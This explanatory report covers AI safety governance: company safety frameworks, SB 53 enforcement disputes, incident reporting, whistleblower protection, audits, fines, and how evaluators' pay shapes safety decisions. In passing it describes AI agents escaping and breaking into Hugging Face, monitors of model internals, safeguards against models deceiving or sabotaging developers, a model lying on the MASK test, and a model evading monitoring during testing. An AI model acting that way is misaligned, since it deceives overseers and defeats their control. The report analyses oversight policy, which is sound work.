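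Some of the new practices were already in place by then. Automated detectors inspected the model's internal activity and passed suspicious cases to more powerful systems. If those systems found a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff were expected to pause the work unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI also required stronger isolation from the internet and kept many Astra workloads paused until they met the new security standard. The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped in July.

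These changes made OpenAI's rules stricter, but it announced them in blog posts instead of a new framework. On 1 September, it rated Astra Critical under the April 2025 version. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to write a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases of the kind used in aviation an "aspirational north star", and OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

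On 5 November, OpenAI released a second Critical model to vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a system in which a model must pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI would train frontier models without live internet access.

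OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. It did not clearly break a promise, because it had written only that it "expected" to update the document before reaching Critical. It could also argue that its posts specified the controls it needed to continue development. But readers have to work out the current rules from a framework and several announcements, and can't easily tell which statements are binding commitments and which describe current practice. A single revised document with a changelog would have fixed this.

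### Whether the rules discourage weaker promises

SB 53 allows companies to weaken their frameworks, but they must publish a reason, which could deter some of them. For example, an executive who wants to drop a test because it would delay a profitable release may keep the test rather than say so publicly.

Anthropic's experience suggests that having to publish a justification is a modest deterrent to weakening a framework. The company openly weakened its pledge less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, and five months later it still received the highest framework grade in the AI Safety Index. However, this is only one case, and the company describes the policy as voluntary. If the need to publish a justification has stopped other companies from weakening their frameworks, outsiders would probably not know.

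Fines already give developers a reason to promise less from the start, and the duty to justify changes may add to it. If Alder promises an outside test and later drops it, it must publish a justification, while a competitor that never promised the test has nothing to explain. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a developer to write "we may use outside testers", which leaves it free to stop using them.

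A recent lawsuit strengthens the case for that advice. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, calling its promises about safety and security deceptive. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major laboratory has identified. Whatever the court decides, other companies' lawyers will probably read their own frameworks more carefully.

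So far there is little direct evidence that disclosure laws have led companies to make vaguer promises. OpenAI adopted its "sufficiently minimize" rule months before SB 53 passed, and Anthropic attributed its retreat from earlier commitments mainly to competition and weak tests. The laws do give companies an incentive to be vague, but companies already had other reasons to avoid firm commitments.

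California could reduce the incentive by specifying more of what a framework must promise, so that a company could not avoid scrutiny by leaving a subject vague. It could also require companies to publish a weaker version some weeks before using it, except in emergencies, so that critics could object before a release. Neither change would remove the pressure from rivals that Anthropic and OpenAI both cite.

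OpenAI has since called for a collective response to that pressure. Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want all developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each capability threshold, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They argue that common standards would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and note that OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage. If every developer had to meet the same standard, a rival's weaker safeguards would no longer be a good reason to rewrite a framework.

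## How published claims are checked and enforced

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time a large frontier developer breaks its published safety framework, but the state has no inspectors who routinely check for breaches. It depends on what companies report, what employees disclose and what outsiders notice. Illinois will add yearly independent audits in 2028. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and impose much larger fines.

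### Broken promises and false statements

SB 53 treats breaking a framework and making a false statement about it as separate violations. Alder, the imaginary large developer, might promise in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every new model for biological risk, then release a model after only one has tested it. Alder would have broken its framework even if it never said anything false. If its transparency report claimed that it followed the framework in full, it would also have made a false statement.

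The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explains that, under the ban on false statements, no frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they are carrying out their frameworks.

A company can defend a false statement only if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. Legislators added this exception to meet opponents' concerns. If Alder's release manager had written confirmation from the second laboratory that its test was complete, she could probably rely on the exception. If she only assumed the test was complete, her belief was honest but perhaps not reasonable. The exception covers only statements, so Alder could still owe a penalty for the missing test. An honest mistake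 might reduce that penalty, because the amount depends on how severe the violation is.

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* (Public.Law). A customer or research group that discovers the missing test can complain to the state or publish what it knows, but it can't sue Alder under SB 53. Whistleblowers who suffer retaliation are an exception, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

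This protects companies from many lawsuits over loosely worded documents, but it makes enforcement depend on one office's priorities and technical knowledge. In early 2026, the attorney general's office was building its own AI expertise through a new oversight programme, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. Americans for Responsible Innovation doubts that such efforts will be enough. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and its own suspicions.

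### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public test of SB 53 came when outsiders compared two of OpenAI's documents. On 5 February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it as the first model the company has treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that threshold but could not rule it out.

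The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleged that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards its framework required. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and the company's reply in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*.

The dispute concerned protections against the model itself, which might deceive its developers or sabotage their research. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to have strong safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" once a model is High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use did not meet the standard for such safeguards, because it reviewed the model's actions only afterwards and so could not prevent harm.

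OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make this condition more explicit in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that indirect tests and expert judgement had shown no such autonomy, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

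The framework mentions long-range autonomy beside the High cybersecurity threshold, but in the column describing the risk, not the one listing the safeguards. Elsewhere, it calls for a report on misalignment safeguards whenever a model is High in any category. But that sentence appears in an entry on long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to autonomous models. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives the same reading as the Midas Project but qualifies it with "probably". Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the criteria did not look ambiguous to him.

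The critics' reading fits the list of safeguards better. OpenAI's reading partly fits the rule's purpose, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less chance of sabotaging anything. But readers could not have known that OpenAI understood the rule this way, and OpenAI could have amended the framework before the release.

Even on OpenAI's reading, it is unclear whether the model lacked the necessary autonomy. In the system card, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for autonomy and reported that American government testers saw the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in an outside test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

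Whether OpenAI breached its framework, as the Midas Project alleges, depends on how widely its staff were using the model, because the framework requires these safeguards for large-scale internal use, not for public release. The system card mentions a "large-scale monitoring system" covering internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which suggests that use was extensive, but it doesn't give the number of people who used this model.

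OpenAI's openness about how it interpreted the framework would help it answer a charge of making false statements, but would not excuse a breach of the framework. OpenAI did not publish its separate compliance document until May, so in February the Preparedness Framework was the natural document to hold it to.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so the public got no official answer about who was right. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account, Gallagher complains that no independent body can settle such disputes before a model is released.

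Gallagher describes two similar cases at other companies. In August 2025, before SB 53 passed, xAI set a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test, arguing that the limit did not apply to coding models. The numerical limit made the conflict easy to spot, but xAI still decided when the limit applied.

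In February 2026, Google released an updated version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had promised new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. A spokesperson first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro covered the update, then added that Google had carried out further safety tests, which outsiders could not see.

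### Incident reports

Developers must report some failures themselves. The critical safety incidents they must report under SB 53 include harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death caused by stolen model weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives or developers lose control of it. New York and the EU require faster reports for some incidents, according to Kodama and Chen, and the National Law Review gives the deadlines in Illinois.

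| Rules | Deadline for reporting |
|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2028) | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm |

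California developers send ordinary reports to Cal OES, the state's emergency office, and urgent ones to an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can also report incidents to Cal OES. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, but Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the law doesn't define "discover". If an engineer notices strange activity on Monday and the security team confirms a break-in ten days later, the company could argue that the period began only with the confirmation.

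The larger gap is in the law's definition of a reportable incident. To address opponents' concerns, legislators narrowed some categories to incidents that cause harm. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 might therefore fall outside the law. It apparently injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had deceived the company to get around its controls and shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's category for serious cybersecurity breaches covers such an attack more easily because it requires neither injury nor deception.

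The EU Code also requires a signatory to update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and to send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The report must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it. This lets officials compare the company's safeguards with what it had promised.

Incident reports are much less useful for finding a broken promise that has not yet caused harm. Alder's missing laboratory test would not count as an incident under any of these rules.

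### Employees who report a breach

An employee who knew about the missing test could report it before anyone was hurt. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

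An earlier draft of SB 53 also protected contractors who report safety problems, but legislators removed that protection before the bill passed. Companies often ask outsiders to test their models, and a contractor who finds that a company ignored a serious jailbreak may know more about the danger than most of its employees. SB 53 does not stop the company from ending her contract for reporting it.

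Other employees in California have some protection under an older law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. Kodama and Chen explain that it protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe to be a violation of state or federal law. A software engineer at Alder could therefore report the missing test, because a large developer that breaks its framework also breaks SB 53. But if Alder had never promised a second test, she would have no violation to report, even if she thought the model was dangerous. Only a covered employee could report the danger itself under SB 53. So a vague framework also reduces protection for employees outside the safety team.

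Covered employees who suffer retaliation can sue. Once an employee shows that a violation probably occurred, the company must prove that it had independent, legitimate reasons for its actions, according to Mondaq. Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that courts can grant only injunctions and attorneys' fees under these provisions. An employee might therefore get an order stopping the retaliation but no damages, though she could still bring claims under other California laws. Legal protection may also matter less to an employee if the company can use her shares to discourage criticism.

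Large developers must give covered employees a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company, with monthly updates on any investigation. From January 2027, the attorney general must send the Legislature an anonymised annual report on the disclosures his office receives. These reports should provide the first evidence of how often covered employees use these protections.

In the EU, signatories of the Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risk and has reasonable grounds to believe it. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection, and they can report directly to the AI Office online.

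### What an audit can establish

An auditor can check a developer's compliance without waiting for an accident or a tip. From 2028, Illinois will require an outside auditor to check each year whether a large developer is following its framework. The developer must publish a redacted summary of the audit and give the full report to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. An earlier version of California's bill included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them.

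An auditor at Alder could check things that a journalist reading its website could not. She could ask for the laboratories' contracts, the dates of their tests and the record of who approved the release, and would soon find that the second laboratory had never tested the model. She could also check whether Alder had authorised everyone with access to the weights, and whether staff received the warnings from a monitoring system.

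But she could not conclude from these records that two laboratories were enough, or that Alder had set its biological threshold at a safe level. If Alder changed its framework to say only that it "may consider" outside testing, next year's auditor could find full compliance even if Alder had arranged no outside testing. Customers might take that finding as evidence that the model was safe.

Gallagher argues that Anthropic's compliance framework defines risk tiers without attaching binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it. She prefers the model used in financial auditing, in which a specialist body writes the accounting standards, a federal regulator oversees that body, and companies do not write the rules their auditors apply.

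The policy analyst Dean Ball, by contrast, thinks SB 53's lack of prescriptive rules may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. Gallagher accepts that legislators should not write the technical details, but doesn't think companies should write them alone. Accounting is an imperfect precedent, since experts know much more about measuring revenue than about testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Still, a standards body could begin with procedural questions that don't depend on the science of such tests, such as how much time outside testers get and whether they can publish their findings.

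Testing a model reveals more about its safety than auditing compliance does. The EU Code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test new models, unless a model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. It recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days of access before release. They can find dangers that the company's framework missed, but they still need a standard for how much danger is acceptable.

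Two California laws of 2026 concern the supply of AI auditors. As originally proposed, SB 813 would have had the state designate private organisations to set standards for AI developers and certify those that met them, and AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors with a way to report misconduct. These versions would have made it easier to find a credible auditor without requiring any frontier developer to hire one. In their Carnegie report, Singer and colleagues conclude that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

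Companies have also promised audits voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord could bring auditors into these companies before Illinois requires them. But it is legally unenforceable, and Trump called it only "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). No regulator can fine a company under it for dismissing its auditor or ignoring the findings.

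### The European Commission's powers

Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand documents from a provider, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require the provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

If Alder told the AI Office that two laboratories had tested its model, officials could ask for both reports. If Alder refused or gave misleading information, the Commission could fine it for that alone. SB 53 gives Cal OES no comparable power to test a model, so California's attorney general would have to investigate to establish the facts.

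The Commission can also question whether a company's safeguards are good enough, because the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risk. A company cannot meet that duty simply by following a weak framework. It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough skilled staff to contest a company's technical judgement, and the Commission has had little time to use its new powers.

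### What a violation costs

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, down from $10 million in an earlier draft. In Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul gave the same two figures for New York when she announced the RAISE Act in December 2025. Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

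The table applies these limits to Dogwood, an imaginary developer with $20 billion in annual revenue.

| Rules | Maximum fine for Dogwood | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|
| California, earlier draft | $10 million | 0.05% |
| California, final law | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.005% |
| New York and Illinois, later violations | $3 million each | 0.015% |
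| EU | $600 million | 3% |

Dogwood earns $1 million, the maximum Californian fine, about every 26 minutes. Its maximum European fine is 600 times as large. The alternative European maximum of €15 million would apply only to a company with less than €500 million in turnover.

Dogwood might save more than $1 million by breaking a promise to do another week of testing. Its weekly revenue is about $385 million. If the delay cost just 1% of that, or about $3.85 million, it would cost almost four times California's maximum penalty for one violation. An executive who cared only about money would then skip the testing even if a fine were certain.

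The comparison leaves out some consequences of getting caught. California could count several violations if Dogwood broke several promises and then made false statements about them, although even 20 maximum penalties would come to only 0.1% of its revenue. A lawsuit could also expose internal documents, frighten customers and occupy senior staff for months. For most large developers, these effects are probably a stronger deterrent than the fine, but they still depend on someone discovering the violation. The European figure is a maximum that the Commission may never impose.

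### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's best-known action is its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September. His department also continued to monitor the wider industry's compliance with California law.

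In its November lawsuit over OpenAI's allegedly deceptive promises, the state asks the court to order changes at the company. Those changes could affect OpenAI much more than a $1 million penalty. But California's general consumer protection laws also prohibit deceptive business practices, so the court could rule without testing SB 53's rules on frameworks. The court is unlikely to decide the case for many months.

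The state acted publicly after an attack that harmed another company, but it would not confirm whether it was investigating the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, which had no obvious victim.

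## How pay affects safety decisions inside a company

Most employees of the leading AI companies, including many who test models for danger, own shares in their employer. If the testers' findings delay a release and the company's value falls, the testers lose money. Paying them in cash would remove that conflict. Companies could also make bonuses depend on safety, hold them back for years, or cancel them after misconduct. Banks, Boeing and the drilling company Transocean have tried versions of these ideas, with mixed results.

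### Salary, bonus and shares

An employee's salary is the same whether or not the company releases a model, so it creates little conflict of interest beyond the wish to keep the job. Companies pay bonuses for individual or company performance, or to keep employees from leaving. OpenAI gave one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers in August 2025, while Meta was trying to recruit OpenAI's staff, according to Particle's *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*.

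Companies usually give shares as grants that vest, which means the employee gains full rights to them gradually by staying. Restricted stock units turn into shares when they vest. Options let the employee buy shares at a fixed price, so they are valuable if the market price rises above it.

OpenAI's share-based pay averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Fortune (2026). New staff in the industry normally wait 12 months before any shares vest. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI halved this wait in April 2025 and dropped it in December. The company was competing for talent, but the change also meant that a new employee would give up less pay by resigning over a safety concern.

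At a private company, staff can usually sell shares only when the company arranges a sale. Deciding who may sell gives the company some influence over its staff, even if it never threatens to take their shares away. In 2025, Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Walter (2026), in *OpenAI-Aktie*, reports that OpenAI spent about $7 billion of its own money buying shares from current and former staff.

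Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. 24 Chasa's *5100 служители на Anthropic станаха милионери след борсовия дебют на компанията* (2026) relays an estimate that about 5,100 employees, 96% of the staff, then held more than $1 million in shares. Mediafax's *Mii de angajați ai Anthropic au devenit milionari peste noapte* (2026) cites a lower estimate of about 2,800 current and former employees. Citing company filings, it also reports that option holders had unrealised gains of about $119 billion at the end of September. About $46 billion of this had not vested, so staff generally had to stay to collect it.

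### What a bad finding costs the evaluator

Suppose an evaluator at Alder, the imaginary large developer, owns $2 million in vested shares. A week before a release, she finds that the model may help novices make a pathogen. She expects that reporting this will delay the release and cut Alder's value by 5%, which would cost her $100,000. She can avoid that loss, at least for now, by saying nothing.

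Options can make the conflict worse. If Alder's shares trade at $100 and she can buy them for $80, each option would earn her $20. A 5% fall in the share price would cut that by a quarter, to $15, so she would lose $500,000 on options worth $2 million. But options that let early employees buy shares for a few cents each rise and fall in value almost exactly as shares do.

But she can also lose money by staying silent if the model later causes an accident. The table assumes that reporting always lowers Alder's value by 5% and always prevents the accident.

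| Her situation | Loss from reporting | Expected loss from silence | Choice that pays better |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk of an accident that affects the share price | $100,000 | $0 | Silence, by $100,000 |
| 10% chance of an accident that halves Alder's value | $100,000 | $100,000 | Neither |
| 20% chance of the same accident | $100,000 | $200,000 | Reporting, by $100,000 |
| 20% chance, but she sells half her shares between the release and the accident | $100,000 | $100,000 | Neither |
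| 1% chance of a catastrophe that destroys Alder | $100,000 | $20,000 | Silence, by $80,000 |
| She owns no shares | $0 | $0 | Neither |

Shares therefore encourage caution when an accident is fairly likely and would happen before the employee can sell. They work badly for the catastrophe with a 1% chance of happening, the kind of risk that safety frameworks mainly address. If that catastrophe caused $100 billion in damage, the expected harm to the public would be $1 billion. Her own expected loss on her shares would be only $20,000, because they cannot fall below zero.

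The conflict is also smaller if the delay only postpones some revenue, the share price soon recovers, and she can wait to sell. If Alder were part of a large group with many other businesses, the delay might cut the group's value by only 0.1%, which would cost her $2,000.

Few evaluators would do this arithmetic before writing a report, and many are used to larger swings in share prices. For example, Anthropic's shares fell by as much as 10% before trading opened on the day after its listing, amid fears that insiders would sell, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. The more realistic worry is that an evaluator with a lot to lose will be slightly too ready to believe that an ambiguous result is harmless.

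Anthropic's rules on selling shares could ease or worsen this conflict. Staff other than the founders could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first set of results. Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday* explains that after that, most must use trading plans that fix the number of shares, the price and the date in advance. An evaluator who finds a serious flaw therefore can't quickly sell before others learn of it. This prevents insider trading and may let managers discuss sensitive findings more openly, but she also bears the full loss if she reports the flaw.

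### The case for paying evaluators in cash

In the LessWrong forum post *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, Scholl (2024) argues that this conflict affects roughly everyone at AI companies whose job is to raise the alarm. Companies pay them substantially in shares, which would probably lose value if the company stopped building and releasing models. Scholl proposes paying risk evaluators in cash instead. The main advantage is that this removes an incentive without requiring anyone to measure safety.

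Some readers of Scholl's post doubted that companies could afford to replace employees' shares with cash. One estimated that large AI laboratories paid mid-level engineers $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in shares, so paying a thousand of them entirely in cash would cost about $600 million more each year. Others replied that very few employees evaluate risk. At OpenAI's average share pay for 2025, replacing the shares of 50 evaluators would cost $75 million a year, about 1% of what the company spent on its 2026 share purchase. The largest developers have enough cash to do this, though a small start-up might not.

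Recruiting evaluators is a harder problem. Mediafax calculates that an Anthropic employee with options to buy 10,000 shares at 52 cents each could have gained about $825,000 at the listing price. An evaluator who had taken the options' original value in cash would have received a tiny fraction of that. Good candidates who expect their company to grow might build models instead of testing them. The company could offer more cash, or invest the money in a broad fund whose value hardly depends on any one release, but it would struggle to match gains like Anthropic's.

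Another drawback is that staff might hesitate to move into an evaluator job with different pay. The company would also have to define which employees count as evaluators, although reviewers of the published frameworks already complain that companies don't make clear who judges risk and who can stop a release.

Another reader argued that people who take all their pay up front have no financial stake in the future, while shareholders lose money if AI goes badly. This is true for the more likely accidents in the table, but it is a weak argument for paying employees in shares when the danger is remote and they can sell first.

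Money is also only one motive. One commenter thought shares might even help if evaluators were completely honest and altruistic, because a warning is more convincing when it costs the person giving it money. Another replied that a company should respond to the evidence whether or not the evaluator loses money. The first agreed in principle but doubted that companies work that way, and still favoured cash. That seems right, since shares won't fix the underlying problem at a company that believes its evaluators only when they sacrifice money.

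Paying safety evaluators in cash instead of shares would probably make their findings more trustworthy without making the company much more likely to act on them. It would not remove their fear of annoying colleagues or losing a promotion, and it would not change the incentives of the people who receive their warnings. An executive with $100 million in shares would lose $5 million if the price fell 5%, and may have the power to overrule the evaluator. An executive with no shares may still badly want a release. Sam Altman has no equity in OpenAI and a salary of about $76,000, according to Fortune, but his reputation depends heavily on the company's success.

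### OpenAI's exit agreements

Shares can also discourage people from speaking out after they leave. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Willison (2024) quotes her finding that anyone who refused to sign or later broke the agreement could lose all their vested shares, which were probably worth millions of dollars.

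Employees had already earned these shares. An evaluator who resigned because she thought a model was unsafe might have had to choose between warning the public and keeping most of her wealth. If her shares were worth $2 million, losing them would have cost her 20 times as much as the 5% fall in the earlier example.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and would not do so if people refused to sign. He admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling vested shares. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes him as writing that he "did not know this was happening and i should have". Piper then reported that Altman's signature appeared on documents giving the company broad power over employees' equity.

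On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promises not to criticise it and told current staff about the change, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

Even if OpenAI never used the power, the threat could have kept people quiet. An outsider would have seen only that former employees were not complaining. Whistleblower laws protect some reports to officials, but a former employee may also want to speak to journalists or other researchers. The 2024 changes removed the direct threat for most people, but a former employee who still owns shares loses money if her criticism lowers their price.

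### Safety measures in a bonus

A company can add an incentive, rather than remove one, by tying part of each bonus to safety. The safety measure must then track the danger that matters, which Transocean's bonus measure did not.

Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, the rig that exploded in the Gulf of Mexico on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people and causing a huge oil spill. A presidential commission blamed decisions by Transocean, BP and Halliburton that saved time and money but created unacceptable risk, according to Insurance Journal (2011). Transocean described 2010 as the best year for safety in its history.

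In a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Transocean (2011) explained how it had calculated its executives' bonuses. Safety made up 25% of the target bonus, divided equally between two measures:

- The injury rate counted every work-related injury or illness that needed more than minor first aid, per 200,000 hours worked. A death counted the same as a cut that needed stitches. The rate was 0.74 against a target of 0.73, which would have earned 95.2% of the target payment.
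- The severity rate gave more points to incidents that could have been worse, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death. It was 35.4 against a target of 38, which earned 134.8%.

Together, these results would have earned executives 115% of their safety bonus target in the year of the disaster. The board's compensation committee cut the injury payment to zero because of the deaths but kept the severity payment, so the executives still received 67.4% of the safety target. Their total bonus was 44.8% of the overall target, with about 17 percentage points coming from safety and the rest from introducing a new company software system. After widespread press coverage, senior executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*.

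Both measures averaged incidents across a fleet of more than 100 rigs, so fewer small injuries elsewhere could offset a catastrophe on one. The severity rate was a better idea because it included harm that could have happened. But its scale stopped at a single death, so a blowout that could kill many people and pollute the sea scored no higher than an accident that could kill one person. The managers responsible for a rig also made the first estimate of severity, although the company reviewed it.

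An AI company could repeat this mistake by rewarding staff for a low rate of harmful answers. Halving the number of rude or biased replies would lower that rate even if one user had obtained a method for making a pathogen.

In 2023, bonuses in Boeing's commercial aircraft business depended 75% on financial results and 25% on operations. After an accident on an Alaska Airlines flight in January 2024 drew attention to the quality of its planes, Boeing raised the operational share to 60% and based it entirely on safety and quality (Fortune, 2024). *How Boeing's Proxy Describes Current-Year Compensation Changes* (Dunshee, 2024) lists the measures, which included less reworking of faulty parts, delivery of older 737 MAX aircraft and fewer employee injuries. Some of these were more closely related to passenger safety than others, since a low injury rate in the factory, for example, doesn't show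 that the aircraft is safe to fly.

Boeing dropped the heavier weight in 2025, when it began using a single score for its executives and much of its workforce, based 80% on financial results and 20% on safety and execution, according to its *2026 Investor Update* (2026). Safety and execution earned 15 of their 20 points that year, but strong cash flow and revenue raised the total bonus to 131% of the target. The bonus would have been 116% of the target even if safety and execution had earned no points.

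Boeing reports that it reduced rework on two aircraft programmes by 30% in 2025 and that the Federal Aviation Administration agreed to a higher production limit for the 737 MAX. These signs are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about the effect of bonuses because the company was also changing its training, inspections and management.

A bonus for few injuries can also encourage people to hide them. A worker with a sprained wrist may stay silent if reporting it would cost the whole team money. The number of reports also depends on how a company treats reporting. When Boeing encouraged employees to use its internal reporting channel, submissions rose by more than 500% in the first two months of 2024 compared with a year earlier, according to Boeing's *Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report 2024* (2024). That increase doesn't mean its aircraft became more dangerous to the same degree,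 but a bonus for fewer reports would have penalized employees for doing what the company had asked.

Probably the most useful lesson for AI companies from older industries is that penalizing staff for the incidents they report can discourage reporting. Some of the most important warnings come from small incidents, such as a model trying to get around its monitoring during a test. If Alder paid staff less whenever they logged such an attempt, they would soon log fewer, and the company might know less about its models. It would do better to reward prompt and accurate reports, and have a separate team judge how serious the incidents are.

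### A condition on the whole bonus

Good financial results can outweigh a poor safety score when safety is only one part of a bonus. A company can prevent this by paying no bonus unless it meets a safety condition. Suppose an Alder manager expects a $200,000 bonus, with 10% of it depending on safety. Skipping a promised test would cost him at most $20,000, and an early release might earn him more than that. If the whole bonus depended on completing the test, he would lose $200,000 by skipping it.

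Companies already attach conditions to pay for reasons other than safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received share units in 2025 that could vest only once the registration for the company's listing took effect, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). A board could similarly make pay conditional on completed safety tests.

Transocean's committee cancelled the executives' entire 2009 bonus after deaths in four regions, but the Deepwater Horizon exploded in April 2010. One case can't establish that penalties after the fact are useless, but it does show their limits. This penalty was discretionary and followed deaths, so it gave managers no advance rule about which precautions they must never skip.

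Boeing set clearer conditions for part of its executives' long-term share awards in 2024. The company had to introduce a survey of its safety culture and set thresholds for when a production problem required a risk assessment. If it didn't finish both tasks until 2025, executives would lose 25% of the payout, and if it took longer, they would lose all of it. Outsiders could understand these conditions, but Boeing could meet them and still build an unsafe plane. The payout also depended on cash flow. Boeing's 2023 awards paid nothing because cash flow was too low, so a safety penalty would have had no effect on them.

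A condition on everyone's bonus can also make it harder to report a failure. If 500 people at Alder each expect $200,000, an evaluator who reveals a missed test could cost her colleagues $100 million in total, and they might resent her for it. Alder could reduce this pressure by applying the condition only to executives and release managers, exempting evaluators, and asking someone outside the release team to check whether the condition was met.

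### Deferral, malus and clawback

Many harms appear long after a company has paid a bonus. The company can hold back part of the money for several years (deferral). It can also cancel pay that it has awarded but not yet released (malus) and recover pay that the employee has already received (clawback).

Suppose Alder awards a manager $400,000 and defers half for four years. If Alder discovers in the third year that he hid a failed test, it can cancel the deferred $200,000 through malus and try to recover the rest through clawback. If it discovers this in the sixth year, malus is no longer available. Clawback may still apply, but he may have spent the money, and Alder may have to sue him.

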